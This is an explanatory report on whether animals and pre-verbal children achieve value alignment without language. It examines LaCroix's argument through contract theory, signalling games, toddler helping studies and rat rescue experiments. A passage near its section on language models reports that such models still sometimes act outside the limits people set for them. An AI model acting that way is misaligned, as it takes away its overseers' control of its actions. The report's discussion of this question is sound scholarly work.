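# Do animals and pre-verbal children show value alignment without language?

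## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Value alignment is the degree to which an agent's aims, and its actions in pursuing them, fit the values of another agent or group. The term is best known from research on artificial intelligence, where the worry is that a system may pursue aims that people do not share. But the same relation can hold between an employer and an employee, a parent and a child, or two animals sharing a burrow. The necessity claim, which the philosopher Travis LaCroix defends in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2024), is that linguistic communication is necessary for robust value alignment in both natural and artificial agents. Animals, very young children and adults without language are the obvious test cases, since many of them help, care for and cooperate with others.

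A man drops a marker on the floor and reaches for it, but it is too far away. An 18-month-old who has just met him picks it up and hands it over. Warneken and Tomasello (2006), in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, gave 24 children of this age ten tasks like this one. For each child, half the tasks presented a real problem and half were controls in which the adult had no problem, such as when he threw the marker down on purpose. In six of the ten tasks, the children did the helpful thing reliably more often when the adult needed it, and 22 of the 24 helped at least once. The adult never asked for help. In 84% of the helping acts, the child moved within the first ten seconds, before the adult had looked at the child or mentioned his problem.

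The child's actions fit what the man wants, usually without either of them speaking. If this kind of fit can amount to robust value alignment, the claim that such alignment requires language is false.

### Value alignment and its neighbours

"Values" has a broad meaning in this debate. In an earlier draft of the argument, *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022), LaCroix uses "values", "objectives" and "interests" as near-synonyms. A rat can therefore have values in this sense if it seeks some things and avoids others, even if it has no principles. LaCroix also writes that his claim doesn't require morality, so it is a separate question whether an animal that helps others is a moral subject (one that sometimes acts for moral reasons) or a moral agent (one that others may hold responsible).

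LaCroix treats alignment as a matter of degree, from perfectly misaligned to perfectly aligned. He calls it robust when it is close enough to perfect for the situation. The higher the stakes, the closer it must be, and arbitrarily high stakes require alignment arbitrarily close to perfect. He deliberately leaves the threshold vague. Applying this account to animals is awkward because he traces the alignment *problem* to delegation, where one party hands a task to another, and the man with the marker has delegated nothing. But in LaCroix's most general wording, the problem is only that two or more agents have to align their values, which covers the man and the child, or two rats.

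Several other ideas lie close to this one, and it is easy to slide between them.

Prosocial behaviour is behaviour that benefits another individual, whatever its motive. *Exploring rodent prosociality* uses the term in roughly this way, for actions that benefit another or improve its well-being, and distinguishes it from empathy, the capacity to feel and understand another's suffering. A dog that barks at a squirrel and happens to scare off a burglar has benefited its owner, but its aim was unrelated to anything the owner cares about. A toddler who tries to hand back the marker but loses it under a cupboard has benefited nobody, though the aim was right.

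Biological altruism is behaviour that raises another's reproductive success and lowers the actor's own, whatever the actor's aims, if it has any. An ant that digs out a trapped relative could count as a biological altruist even if it had no aims, and there would then be no aims to compare with anyone's values.

Psychological altruism is helping out of concern for the other's welfare and not for one's own gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* (2026) gives two examples that distinguish it from biological altruism. A parent who acts out of concern for its offspring is a psychological altruist but not a biological one, because the offspring's success is also the parent's. An animal that helps an unrelated animal to get help back is a biological altruist but not a psychological one.

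Alignment requires neither. LaCroix mentions a grocer who fills an online order with food close to its expiry date, which is misalignment. A grocer who packs fresh vegetables purely to keep the customer does what she values, at least while it is profitable, without caring about her. Keeping psychological altruism separate is also practical, because philosophers still argue over whether humans are ever psychological altruists. If alignment depended on it, the human cases would be in doubt along with the animal ones.

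Obedience is doing what somebody orders. A small child told to clear the table may sweep the plates into the bin, which follows the order but is not what the parent wanted. The toddlers with the marker were not obeying, because nobody had given them an order.

### Language and simple signalling

LaCroix uses "linguistic communication" to mean natural language, spoken or signed, or more exactly the capacities behind it rather than any particular language such as English. Simple signalling is communication by cries, gestures, gaze, scents or fixed calls that lack the structure of language, and organisms from bacteria to bees to primates use it. The man's outstretched arm is a simple signal, if he means it as a signal.

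LaCroix relies most on compositionality, the feature of language by which the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts and how the speaker combines them. "The dog bit the child" and "the child bit the dog" have the same words but different meanings. With a limited vocabulary and a finite set of rules, people can produce and understand an unlimited number of sentences, including some about things that are absent or have not happened yet.

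In non-trivial composition, one part of an expression changes what another part contributes. In "former champion", for example, "former" tells us that the person is no longer a champion. LaCroix counts "cute dog" as trivial composition because it describes something that is both cute and a dog. Two calls in a row, each with its own meaning, could achieve as much, so putting two signals side by side is not enough for non-trivial composition.

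Some animal communication systems are elaborate, such as the honeybee's waggle dance and the putty-nosed monkey's sequences of "pyow" and "hack" calls. LaCroix still classes these as signalling rather than language because, on his reading of the literature in 2022, nobody had found non-trivial compositionality outside human language. That classification is empirical, so a discovery about monkey or ape calls could change it. Such a discovery would not weaken the necessity claim, because the animals would then count as language users of a sort and no longer be possible counterexamples.

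"Pre-verbal" describes only what a child can say, and infants commonly understand some words months before they speak. Warneken and Tomasello call their 18-month-olds "prelinguistic or just-linguistic". A toddler is therefore a less clear case of a mind without language than a rat is, even in a test where nobody speaks.

### What would refute the necessity claim

R stands for robust value alignment between two agents, and L for their ability to communicate linguistically. The necessity claim is R → L, which means that whenever two agents have R, they also have L. LaCroix says he means the ordinary conditional of logic, and gives the equivalent form that robust value alignment is not possible without natural language. Only a case of R without L conflicts with the claim, and one sound case is enough to refute it, however many other cases agree with it.

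The claim concerns the ability to communicate linguistically, so a test case needs at least one party who lacks that ability. Two friends who carry a sofa downstairs in silence are not a counterexample, because they can talk. Nor are people who share a language and still betray each other. They have L without R, and LaCroix is explicit that language is not sufficient for alignment. Animals that have no language and treat each other badly have neither L nor R. They fit the claim but are weak evidence for it, since they may lack something else that alignment needs.

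LaCroix does not regard his main arguments as definitive. If they fail, he falls back on the weaker claim that language is highly valuable for aligning values. A single animal or toddler that showed value alignment without language could not refute that claim.

A supposed counterexample can fail in three ways.

The alignment may be too weak. LaCroix grants that simple communication is enough to align simple values, and he cites Warneken and Tomasello's experiments on helpful infants. In his view, early helping grows more complex alongside language, and non-human primates show only "proto-moral" behaviour. He also responds to a proposed counterexample from machine learning. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes behaviour and works out which goals would explain it, so it might seem to learn values without being told them. LaCroix answers that many different goals fit the same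 behaviour, which leaves too much ambiguity. That difficulty is real, but it is less serious when the situation makes one goal far more plausible than the rest, as when a man strains towards a marker.

The trouble with this reply is that LaCroix measures "robust" alignment in two ways, which can give different answers. One measure is the stakes, and the other is complexity, since he also ties robust alignment to complex environments and agents with complex incentives. Little is at stake with a marker, so by the first measure a modest fit between child and adult would already be robust enough. By the second, the marker is the kind of simple case he concedes gestures can handle. The standard has to be settled before looking at the case, because anyone who switches between the measures as needed can dismiss every case, and anyone who counts as robust only the alignment that language makes possible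 has made the claim true by definition.

Language may also have an unnoticed influence, since a toddler who hears no words during the test may have learned to help from words at home. Warneken and Tomasello think 18-month-olds are too young to have had much verbal encouragement to help, but they did not measure this. *Better Language — Faster Helper* examines the relation between toddlers' language ability and their helping, including how long they take to return a dropped spoon. A link between the two would not show on its own that language leads to helping, because a child who is ahead in general may be both more talkative and quicker to help. The same problem applies to LaCroix's observation that helping and language develop in parallel. Earlier exposure to language could hardly explain helping in rats.

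Finally, behaviour that looks like a rescue may not be alignment. Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011), in *Helping a cagemate in need*, put a free rat in an arena with a companion shut in a restrainer, and within days the free rat was opening the door quickly. However, *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?* reports that rats which have released a companion over a series of trials keep opening the box when it is empty, and *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice* attributes similar behaviour in mice to their interest in the restraint device. If an animal opens the box simply because it likes to, the other animal's wish to get out plays no part in its aims. There is also evidence against this explanation. In a test by Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019), in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, rats opened the restrainer more often and sooner when it held a cagemate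 than when it was empty.

### Five questions for every case

An ant, a dog and a one-year-old are hard to compare without common criteria, so this report uses the same five questions for all three.

1. Whose values does the behaviour serve? They might be those of one companion, of a whole group or of a partner from another species, or the helper may serve only itself. With the marker the answer is one man's goal of the moment, which is rather less than what most people mean by a person's values.

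2. What moves the agent? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the general assumption in this field that behaviour alone does not make a creature moral, and the point carries over to claims about concern. Rhesus monkeys have gone without food when taking it meant an electric shock for another monkey. They may have cared about the other monkey, or they may have found its reaction more unpleasant than hunger. Similar doubts surround toddlers. When Paulus (2019), in *Is young children's helping affected by helpees' need?*, let children choose between a person who needed help and one who did not, 3.5-year-olds preferred to help the needy person and 1.5-year-olds did not.

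3. What information passes, and by what signals? An outstretched arm can show which object somebody wants. It cannot convey that he wants the marker back tomorrow, or that he wants it only if nobody else is using it. Much of the dispute over the necessity claim turns on how much alignment is possible with signals as thin as that.

4. Does the behaviour hold in new situations and against self-interest? A habit can fit another's values by luck, and the luck tends to run out when the situation changes. Warneken and Tomasello (2007), in *Helping and Cooperation at 14 Months of Age*, found that 14-month-olds reliably handed over things an adult was reaching for but did not reliably help with a closed cabinet, a slipping book or a spoon inside a box. Self-interest is a different test. A shared interest can look like alignment until the interests part, so one wants cases in which helping costs something.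 *Human infants can override possessive tendencies to share valued items with others* describes such a version of the marker task, in which the adult drops the 19-month-old's own favourite toy or drinking bottle, things the child has some reason to keep.

5. Does somebody else's language do part of the work? The helper may have no language while the people around it have plenty. In one task in *Prosocial behavior in toddlerhood and early childhood*, the experimenter drops a pen near an 18-month-old and says "my pen" several times before she is supposed to reach for it. A child who understands even the word "pen" has then had more than a gesture to go on. Parents can do the same over months, and so can a trainer who works out in words what an animal is to learn and then teaches it with rewards.

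## The argument that robust value alignment requires language

LaCroix thinks that failures of alignment come mainly from what one party knows and the other doesn't, and much less from a difference in what they want. Suppose a woman leaves her flat to a friend for a month. He wants whatever she wants for the flat, and he still kills her fern, because he waters it every day and only she knows that it rots in wet soil. Better motives would not have saved the fern, but a sentence from her would have. In his 2022 draft, LaCroix builds a general argument on situations of this kind, in seven steps:

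1. A principal-agent problem is the difficulty that arises when one party (the principal) has another (the agent) act on its behalf. Such problems are mainly problems of information asymmetry, in which one party knows something relevant that the other does not.
2. Value alignment problems have the same structure as principal-agent problems.
3. So value alignment problems are mainly problems of information asymmetry.
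4. Solving a problem of information asymmetry takes some capacity to transfer information, and the more complex the asymmetry, the more robust that capacity has to be.
5. So solving value alignment problems takes a capacity to transfer information, and solving complex ones takes a robust capacity.
6. Linguistic communication is a uniquely robust capacity for transferring information.
7. So solving sufficiently complex value alignment problems takes linguistic communication.

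Steps 3, 5 and 7 are inferences, so the argument depends on the other four. In the version that *Philosophical Studies* accepted in 2024, LaCroix reduces the list to three claims: the alignment problem is a type of principal-agent problem, principal-agent problems are fundamentally about information transfer, and language can transfer information at any level of specificity. The reasoning is the same, but he now develops it mainly for AI and treats the human evidence separately.

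### Values, information and contracts

Step 2 depends on LaCroix's "structural definition" of the value alignment problem. On this definition, the problem can arise when one actor (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent), either because the agent's objective function doesn't match what the principal really wants or because one of them has information the other lacks. An objective function is the numerical score that a machine-learning system is trained to raise or lower, and it stands in for its designers' goal. The definition names a human principal and an artificial agent, but LaCroix intends the necessity claim to cover natural agents too.

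The definition puts the two conditions side by side. The argument gives priority to information, and the 2022 draft shows why by crossing them in a two-by-two table, which comes to this:

| | Both parties share the relevant information | One party has private information |
|---|---|---|
| **Their values agree** | No problem | A problem can arise, because the agent may mean well and act wrongly |
| **Their values conflict** | No problem, because a contract can control the agent | A problem can arise |

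The fern example shows why shared values might not be enough. A less obvious result, from contract theory, is that conflicting values do no harm when everyone has the same information. Laffont and Martimort (2001) explain in *The Theory of Incentives I* that if an agent had different objectives but no private information, the principal could offer a contract that made the agent do exactly what the principal would have done.

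Suppose a landowner wants a field dug, which is worth 100 to her. A labourer would rather rest, and would need at least 40 to make up for the effort of digging. If she can see whether he digs, she offers a contract that pays him 45 for digging the field and fines him otherwise. He digs, which leaves him 5 better off than if he had turned the job down, and her 55 better off. The contract has aligned his actions with her aims without changing his preferences, since he would still rather rest.

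Private information spoils this arrangement, and LaCroix lists three kinds. Hidden knowledge is something the agent knows about himself that the principal cannot find out, such as a job applicant's skills. If digging might cost the labourer either 40 or 70, and only he knows which, the landowner has to offer at least 70 to be sure the field gets dug, and a strong labourer whose cost is only 40 gains an extra 30. Hidden action is conduct that the principal cannot observe. Adam Smith, whom Laffont and Martimort quote, reported that French landowners complained of tenants who used the master's cattle for carting, where the tenant kept all the profit, instead of for cultivation, where he kept only a share. The third kind is non-verifiability, where both parties know what happened but no third party, such as a court, can establish it.

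That last kind fits the argument badly. If the landowner and the labourer can both see that the field is dug, neither has information that the other lacks. She can still refuse to pay, and he cannot enforce payment if no court can confirm the work.

The same difficulty affects the contract result itself. Laffont and Martimort assume that the principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and that a benevolent court enforces the contract and penalises anyone who departs from it. They warn that the second assumption only looks innocuous. Nobody pays a penalty when everything goes to plan, but without the court, a labourer who expects not to be paid will rest, however well informed everyone is. LaCroix acknowledges that the result is provable only within an idealised economic model, and that one may question how well it applies to real interactions.

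This matters for animals and infants because they have no courts. An animal may understand that another wants its food and still keep the food. So step 1 holds for parties who can rely on enforcement or a substitute for it. Laffont and Martimort mention one substitute, the wish to protect one's reputation in repeated dealings.

LaCroix could reply that contracts need language, since somebody has to specify what the labourer must do and by when. This is true of detailed contracts. But on this reply, language would be necessary because people use it to make commitments, and commitments are not mentioned in the seven steps. The reply would also leave open whether creatures without language have other ways of holding each other to a bargain.

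The top right cell, where values agree and information is private, raises a smaller problem. Laffont and Martimort say incentive theory has two basic ingredients, conflicting objectives and decentralised information. They assign cases with identical objectives to a separate field, the theory of teams, which studies how to coordinate people who already want the same thing. LaCroix uses "principal-agent problem" more widely, which matters little because the harm to the fern is the same under either label. But he goes too far in calling information asymmetries both necessary and sufficient for such problems. When two parties want the same thing, private information does harm only if the one who has to act lacks it. If the friend knew more about ferns than the owner did, that would be a good reason to leave him in charge of the flat.

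LaCroix has since qualified the priority of information for AI. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix 2026) describes misalignment along three axes: how well the system's objectives capture the principal's goals, how information is distributed, and which people count as principals. He still holds that conflicting values are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem between humans. But badly specified objectives alone can produce one between a human and an AI system, because the system has only the values its designers program, and nobody can specify an objective completely and correctly. Step 3 therefore needs weakening for AI. One might answer that a badly specified objective is itself information that failed to get from the designer to the machine, so step 3 would still cover the case. The revision does not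 affect natural agents, who have values of their own.

Nyrup (2026) raises a more basic doubt in *Travis LaCroix's Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, a review of LaCroix's textbook. In the traditional principal-agent problem, the agent usually knows more than the principal about its own behaviour and abilities. An AI system may have no such knowledge, so Nyrup is not convinced that the analogy with AI alignment is a deep one. He suggests reserving "value alignment problem" for the objectives axis and treating the rest as other problems of delegation.

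Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to the language claim. Nyrup does not discuss it, but his suggestion would still remove step 2. If alignment concerns only aims, the friend who killed the fern was perfectly aligned but ill-informed, and his ignorance is not evidence about what alignment requires. On the broader definition, which also covers what an agent does to pursue its aims, killing the fern was a failure of alignment and the argument can continue.

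### How much a signal can carry

In a footnote, LaCroix describes a small game that shows what is right about steps 4 to 6, which are about communication. The principal picks a number, the agent has to guess it, and both are paid if the guess is correct, so their interests are identical. He notes that simple signalling games have a similar structure.

Suppose there are eight equally likely states and only the principal sees which one holds. The agent chooses among eight acts, each right in exactly one state. Without a signal, the pair succeeds 1/8 of the time, whichever act the agent chooses.

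If the principal has two signals, the agent can respond with at most two different acts, and two acts can be right in at most two states, so the best possible success rate is 2/8. By the same reasoning, it is k/8 with k signals, for any k up to eight. The pair can reach that limit by giving k − 1 of the states a signal each and using the last signal for all the remaining states. When the agent hears the last signal, it does the act that is right for one of the remaining states. With this method, the pair succeeds half the time with four signals and every time with eight.

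Although the two players never disagree, their success depends entirely on how many signals they have, which supports step 4. But the game doesn't require grammar, since eight unrelated cries would work as well as English.

Grammar starts to matter as the number of states grows. Suppose the woman with the flat has ten yes-or-no wishes, such as whether to water the fern and whether to let the cat out. Each wish doubles the number of possible combinations, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If every combination had its own fixed signal, the two friends would have to learn 1,024 separate signals. If they have a word for each option and can combine words, they need only 20 words, two for each wish. Somebody who knows those words can also understand a combination that nobody has used before.

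Combining words saves far fewer signals when there are only a few wishes to express. Three yes-or-no wishes have eight possible combinations, which take either eight fixed signals or six words that can be combined. Two wishes take four of either, so combining words saves none. LaCroix, citing work by the philosopher Shane Steinert-Threlkeld, says that compositional signalling helps only when the world is complex enough.

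Even the large saving doesn't quite require language in LaCroix's sense, because an animal could gain all of it by stringing fixed calls together. The meanings of the 20 words simply add up, as in "fern dry, cat in, blinds down", which he calls trivial composition. Wishes like "let the cat out unless next door's dog is in the garden" need non-trivial composition, because "unless" makes the rest of the request conditional. Much of what people value is conditional like this, so such wishes support step 6 better than the count of signals does.

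The arithmetic also leaves out time and surroundings. If the two friends are in the flat together, he can point at the fern and the watering can, and she can nod or shake her head. Ten such exchanges settle all ten wishes with only those two signals from her. LaCroix, drawing on the psychologist Michael Tomasello, similarly grants that partners who share enough common ground can commit to a joint action without complex language. But pointing fails when the thing is absent or hasn't happened yet, as with a plumber who may call next week.

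Information can also reach a principal without anybody communicating it. In 1835 Charles Babbage, whom Laffont and Martimort quote, hoped for machines that would record how much work they did, as a steam engine counts its strokes. Such a counter would show an employer what a worker might otherwise hide, and it has no grammar. Step 4 is right that something has to carry the information, but step 6 holds only if language can do something that counters, gestures and direct observation cannot do even together.

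Some alignment problems surely do require language, and the game suggests where the boundary lies. With n equally likely states and k signals, k no greater than n, the best success rate is k/n. The stakes determine what rate is acceptable. Eight signals for nine states give 8/9, or about 89%, which is good enough for choosing someone's biscuits but not for handling their medicines. Eight signals for 1,024 states give less than 1%, which is too low for almost any purpose. Real states are rarely equally likely, and if eight of the 1,024 came up on 95% of occasions, the best success rate with eight signals would be at least 95%. Still, for any fixed set of signals and any given stakes, the signals are no longer enough once the number of states grows large enough.

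LaCroix's argument shows that value alignment requires language above some level of complexity, but it does not establish what that level is. Calling language "uniquely robust" does not establish it either, because language is necessary only for problems too complex for every other method. Identifying those problems requires knowing how much simple signalling can do.

Step 7 also doesn't establish the necessity claim, because it concerns complex problems, while LaCroix defines robust alignment by the stakes. Climbers on the same rope sometimes communicate by tugging on it. Their lives may depend on the message, yet they need only a handful of messages. Climbers can talk, so this isn't a counterexample, but it shows that people may need only very simple information even when the stakes are very high. To get from step 7 to the necessity claim, LaCroix would need a further premise, missing from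 the seven steps, that every case of robust alignment involves more information than simple signals can carry.

### Fixed objectives and learning by watching

LaCroix's second argument starts from the history of AI. In early "symbolic" AI, programmers wrote explicit rules for what a system should do. This worked for simple tasks but failed for complex ones, because the number of situations to cover grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no conditions already make 1,024 situations. Machine learning did better because its systems learn many of their rules from data.

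LaCroix points out that the objectives of learning programs have stayed rigid. A program that learns to label photographs adjusts itself to reduce a "loss", a number that measures how far its guesses are from the correct labels. It may become very flexible at recognising things, but its designers chose the loss, and the program has no way to find out during training if they change their minds about what they want. He expects that values will have to become flexible, as rules for action did, and he thinks keeping a system informed of what people currently value will require linguistic communication.

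LaCroix's analogy can also be used against his argument. He says learning succeeded where hand-written rules failed partly because people find it hard to put their intuitive knowledge into words. Values may well be hard to state too, since many people can recognise a tactless remark but could not write down what makes it tactless. If so, a flexible system might learn values better from examples than from being told about them.

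Inverse reinforcement learning attempts this by inferring goals from behaviour. LaCroix's first objection is that behaviour is ambiguous. A woman who passes the bakery every morning and stops at the café may love coffee, dislike bread, be meeting somebody or be avoiding the baker. A reward function (the scoring rule such a program uses to represent a goal) that gives every outcome the same score would even fit any behaviour, because nothing she could do would be a mistake.

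LaCroix has other objections. The computation required tends to grow disproportionately with the size of the problem. The method also assumes that the person it observes is acting optimally, which people generally don't do. Such a program would classify a smoker who wants to quit as someone who values smoking. Observing people is also slower than asking them. When the stakes are high, there may not be time to collect enough observations, and what the program learned in advance goes out of date as values change.

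If asking is merely faster, language is highly valuable but not necessary, and LaCroix falls back on this weaker claim. He comes closest to showing that language is necessary with the urgent cases, in which an agent has to learn of a new wish at once and has no behaviour to learn it from. Even then, a simple signal may be enough if the wish is simple.

The objection from ambiguity is more serious, but it may apply to language too. LaCroix notes in a footnote that it is effectively the rule-following problem of Ludwig Wittgenstein and Saul Kripke. In Kripke's version, everything a person has ever done with the word "plus" is consistent with her meaning addition, but also with her meaning any of countless other functions that give different answers only for sums she has never attempted. So if we can never tell someone's goal from a limited amount of behaviour, we can never tell what she means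 from a limited amount of speech either, yet children learn to talk from a limited amount of speech.

Something must narrow down the possibilities for the child, such as a shared sense of what people usually talk about and want. The same thing could narrow down the possible goals behind an action. Ambiguity should then be most serious when the observer has little in common with whoever it is watching, as when a computer program observes a person. It should be less serious between two animals of the same species, which have the same needs and face the same dangers.

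### Evidence from human evolution

People have always had children, who are agents of human-level intelligence that their parents cannot fully control and whose values may differ from their parents' values. LaCroix takes this example from the writer Brian Christian and treats it as a sort of proof that values can be aligned in such agents. He attributes this partly to language, which people use to pass on their norms, goals and values to the next generation.

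His evolutionary evidence comes largely from Ronald Planer and Kim Sterelny, who hold that "with greater cooperation comes greater communication". One reason is reputation, because some forms of cooperation are stable only if group members know how the others have behaved, and know that everyone else knows it too. In a small band, people can watch one another. Once they spend their days apart, somebody has to report what happened at another place and time, which takes more sophisticated communication. Language also helps each generation learn accurately from the last, so that small improvements accumulate.

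People who share less common ground have to spell out more. LaCroix cites research on children's sign languages in which less common ground seems to go with richer vocabulary and structure. He also cites studies that link language to children's understanding of other minds.

All this makes it plausible that large, scattered human groups need language. It is much weaker evidence about two individuals who are in the same place, want simple things and can see each other. LaCroix finds it "difficult to imagine" how robust human cooperation could have evolved without matching advances in communication, and he may be right. But human evolution happened only once, and many things changed together, so it is hard to tell which depended on which. Part of his evidence even suggests that cooperation came first. If language evolved partly because cooperation required it, people's ancestors were already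 cooperating in fairly demanding ways when they had little or no language.

In the 2022 draft, LaCroix includes helpful infants and "proto-moral" primates in the same account. He expects some alignment without language, so a toddler who hands over a dropped marker doesn't contradict his argument.

But if alignment rose steadily as communication improved, that would support only his weaker claim. The necessity claim holds only if there is a degree of alignment that creatures without language never reach, however long they live together and however much is at stake. The parallel growth of helping and language in children cannot show that such a limit exists, so one has to look at how much alignment animals and infants actually achieve.

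### Language models as a test

In 2024 LaCroix did not think language models had any linguistic ability of the relevant kind, although they might seem to offer a more direct test of the argument because they are artificial systems that produce language. He called them impressive "syntax engines" that learn the form of language without its meaning. On this view a chatbot's output is literally meaningless, and seems meaningful only because human readers project meaning and understanding onto it. He thought reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers help to train it, had made the models useful enough to sell, which is not the same as aligning them with humanity's values.

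LaCroix allowed that, for certain kinds of misalignment, his argument requires only a functional understanding of language, shown by what a system can do with it, and not consciousness or some other inner quality. Models have since become much better at carrying out long, unfamiliar tasks from written instructions, so it is harder to deny that they understand language in this sense. They still sometimes act outside the limits that people set for them, as one would expect if language is not sufficient for alignment.

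LaCroix adds that if a future model demonstrably understood language and this brought us closer to aligned AI, it would be further evidence for his claim. That evidence would be limited, because the claim that alignment requires language is consistent with both aligned and misaligned models that have language. Only an aligned agent without language could refute the claim.

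## Rats and mice that help companions in trouble

Rats are well suited to testing for alignment without language because an experimenter can easily give one rat a problem that only another rat can solve. In their 2011 experiment, Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues trapped a rat in a restrainer, a narrow tube that its free cagemate could open by tipping the door over to one side. This took some force, and nobody had trained the free rat to do it.

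Each pair had one session a day for 12 days. If the free rat had not opened the door by a set time, the experimenter opened it halfway so that either rat could open it fully, and the session counted as a failure. The team did this because some rats in earlier trials had failed for a few days and then stopped trying.

Thirty rats had a cagemate trapped in a restrainer, and 40 others served as controls. Twenty of the controls had an empty restrainer, eight had one with a toy rat inside, and 12 had an empty one plus a cagemate behind a perforated screen, to test whether a companion out of reach was enough to make a rat open doors. By the end, 23 of the 30 rats with a trapped cagemate were opening the door regularly, compared with 5 of the 40 controls. All six females learned to open it, but 7 of the 24 males did not. Learning took about a week. The rats froze at first when the door fell over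 but not later, which suggests that they had come to expect it.

Another group faced two restrainers, one holding a cagemate and the other five chocolate chips. From the sixth day on, these rats opened both about equally fast, whereas rats whose other restrainer was empty opened the chocolate one first. The free rats ate 3.5 chips on average and their companions got the rest, although a free rat could have eaten all the chocolate before freeing its cagemate. The team concludes that freeing a cagemate is worth about as much to a rat as chocolate.

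That may not be very much. In *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Shan and colleagues (2016) gave eight rats a harmless injection of salt water before each session with a restrainer that held only chocolate. The rats opened it on an average of 2 of the 12 days. The rats in the 2011 experiment also didn't have to choose, since they could free the cagemate and still eat. Helping meant a short delay and losing a little over one chip.

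### A cagemate in the water

Sato, Tan and colleagues (2015), in *Rats demonstrate helping behavior toward a soaked conspecific*, used water instead of a tube. One rat stood in a pool 45 mm deep, and its cagemate could let it out onto dry ground by rolling a round door aside. Nine of ten helpers learned to open the door. When the rat behind the door was dry, only one of eight helpers opened it, and only on some days.

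The team then swapped the roles. Rats that had stood in the water learned to free their companions much faster than the first helpers had. Sato and colleagues see this as a possible sign of empathy, since a rat that knows what the water is like may respond more strongly to another rat in it. But these rats had also watched a cagemate open the same door repeatedly, and the team acknowledges that rats can learn by watching. Testing rats that had been in the water but had never seen the door open would separate the two explanations. When another team tried the task with 16 rats of a different strain, none opened the door for a soaked cagemate, even after being soaked themselves.

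In a further test, five helpers learned to open a door to free a cagemate, and five learned to open one to get chocolate cereal. Each rat was then given both doors. The rats trained with a cagemate went to the cagemate first in 78% of trials, and those trained with cereal did so in 48%. Sato and colleagues conclude that both groups valued helping more than food. This is doubtful for the cereal-trained group, whose choices were close to chance. The other group had learned that doors lead to cagemates, so its preference may be partly habit. None of the rats was short of food, and again they could open both doors.

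### Whom rats help

In *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014) used the restrainer again and varied which rat they trapped in it. The free rats were all male Sprague-Dawleys, a white strain. The trapped rats were either Sprague-Dawleys or Long-Evans rats, which are black and white. When the trapped rat was a stranger, the researchers used a different one each day.

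| Free rat's history | Trapped rat | Rats that learned to open |
|---|---|---|
| Lived with its own strain | Cagemate of its own strain | 6 of 8 |
| Lived with its own strain | Strangers of its own strain | 10 of 12 |
| Lived with its own strain | Long-Evans strangers | 4 of 16 |
| Living with a Long-Evans rat | That Long-Evans cagemate | 5 of 7 |
| Had once lived with a Long-Evans rat | Long-Evans strangers | 8 of 12 |
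| Grew up in a Long-Evans litter | Long-Evans strangers | 5 of 8 |
| Grew up in a Long-Evans litter | Strangers of its own strain | 1 of 8 |

The later rows contradict the inborn preference for a rat's own kind that the first three rows seem to show. After about two weeks with one Long-Evans rat, most free rats helped Long-Evans strangers. Rats raised from birth by Long-Evans mothers helped Long-Evans rats and mostly ignored their own strain. The only one that helped its own strain had spent longer than the others with a pup of that strain.

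The fostering result comes from very few animals. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues report a p-value of 0.04 for the last two rows, which is the probability of a difference this large if the trapped rat's strain didn't matter. They used a chi-square test, which is unreliable for groups this small. Fisher's exact test on the same counts gives about 0.12. The overall pattern has stronger support, since across all rows 34 of 47 rats learned to free a rat of a familiar strain, compared with 5 of 24 for an unfamiliar strain.

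Rats learn whom to help from the rats they spend time with, and they extend what they learned from one individual to others like it. This doesn't require language, but the group they help is narrow. The effect doesn't appear in every study or at every age. The review *In search of prosociality in rodents* covers seven studies of strain and familiarity, four of which found a difference. It also describes adolescent rats that, unlike adult rats, shared as much with outsiders as with their own group.

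Early company may affect whether rodents help. Mice usually groom a stressed companion more than a calm one. In *Adolescent Social Isolation Induces Persistent Impairments in Emotional Discrimination and Helping Behavior*, mice that had lived alone since weaning did not show this preference as adults, although they sniffed the stressed companion as much as other mice did.

### Company, distress or curiosity

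A rat that frees a trapped companion can usually interact with it afterwards, and may open the restrainer door for that reason. In 2011, Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues tried to rule this out by letting the trapped rat leave only into a separate arena, out of the helper's reach. Nine rats kept opening the door for about a month, and they eventually stopped opening an empty restrainer. But all nine had first spent 12 days in the ordinary set-up, where opening the door let them interact with the freed rat.

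The psychologist Alan Silberberg and his colleagues therefore ran the conditions in the other order. Rats that started with the separate exit did not learn to free the trapped rat. They learned once freeing it brought them company, and then kept freeing it when the company stopped. The persistence that had looked like concern may have occurred because the rats still expected company. Over time, the trapped rats also often went back into the tube voluntarily, so it is unclear how much they wanted to get out.

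In a more direct test by another team, 19 rats could enter a chamber with a restrained rat, a chamber with a loose rat or an empty chamber. Entering the restrained rat's chamber freed it, but the rats could interact with either companion only through a grid. Over the first 12 sessions, they chose the loose rat 48% of the time, the restrained rat 30% and the empty chamber 23%. Over the next 12, they chose the restrained rat least often. This is hard to reconcile with a strong wish to free others. However, the rats may not have understood that their choice released anyone, because an experimenter opened the restrainer by pulling a cord.

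Other results are harder to explain by company alone. Sato's rats rarely opened the door to a dry cagemate, although it would have been company too. Schwartz, Silberberg and colleagues found that rats preferred releasing a wet rat to releasing one on dry ground, but after five more experiments they attributed this to social contact and the attraction of being near a pool. The review *O Sister, Where Art Thou?* describes a later experiment in which rats pulled a chain to let a soaked rat into a separate chamber, where they could not meet it. The findings about strain fit either explanation, because rats may simply prefer the company of familiar strains. Company probably explains much, but perhaps not all, of how rats learn to open the door.

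The helper may also be trying to end its own distress. There is good evidence that rodents experience emotional contagion, which means they automatically catch another individual's emotional state. The trapped rat struggles, calls or gives off a scent, and the free rat becomes upset too. Opening the door removes the source of the upset, and the relief makes the rat more likely to open it again. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues distinguish this from empathic concern, in which the helper keeps the other's feelings separate from its own and acts for the other's sake. They favour empathy as the explanation but concede that the rats may have been acting to end either their own distress or their companion's.

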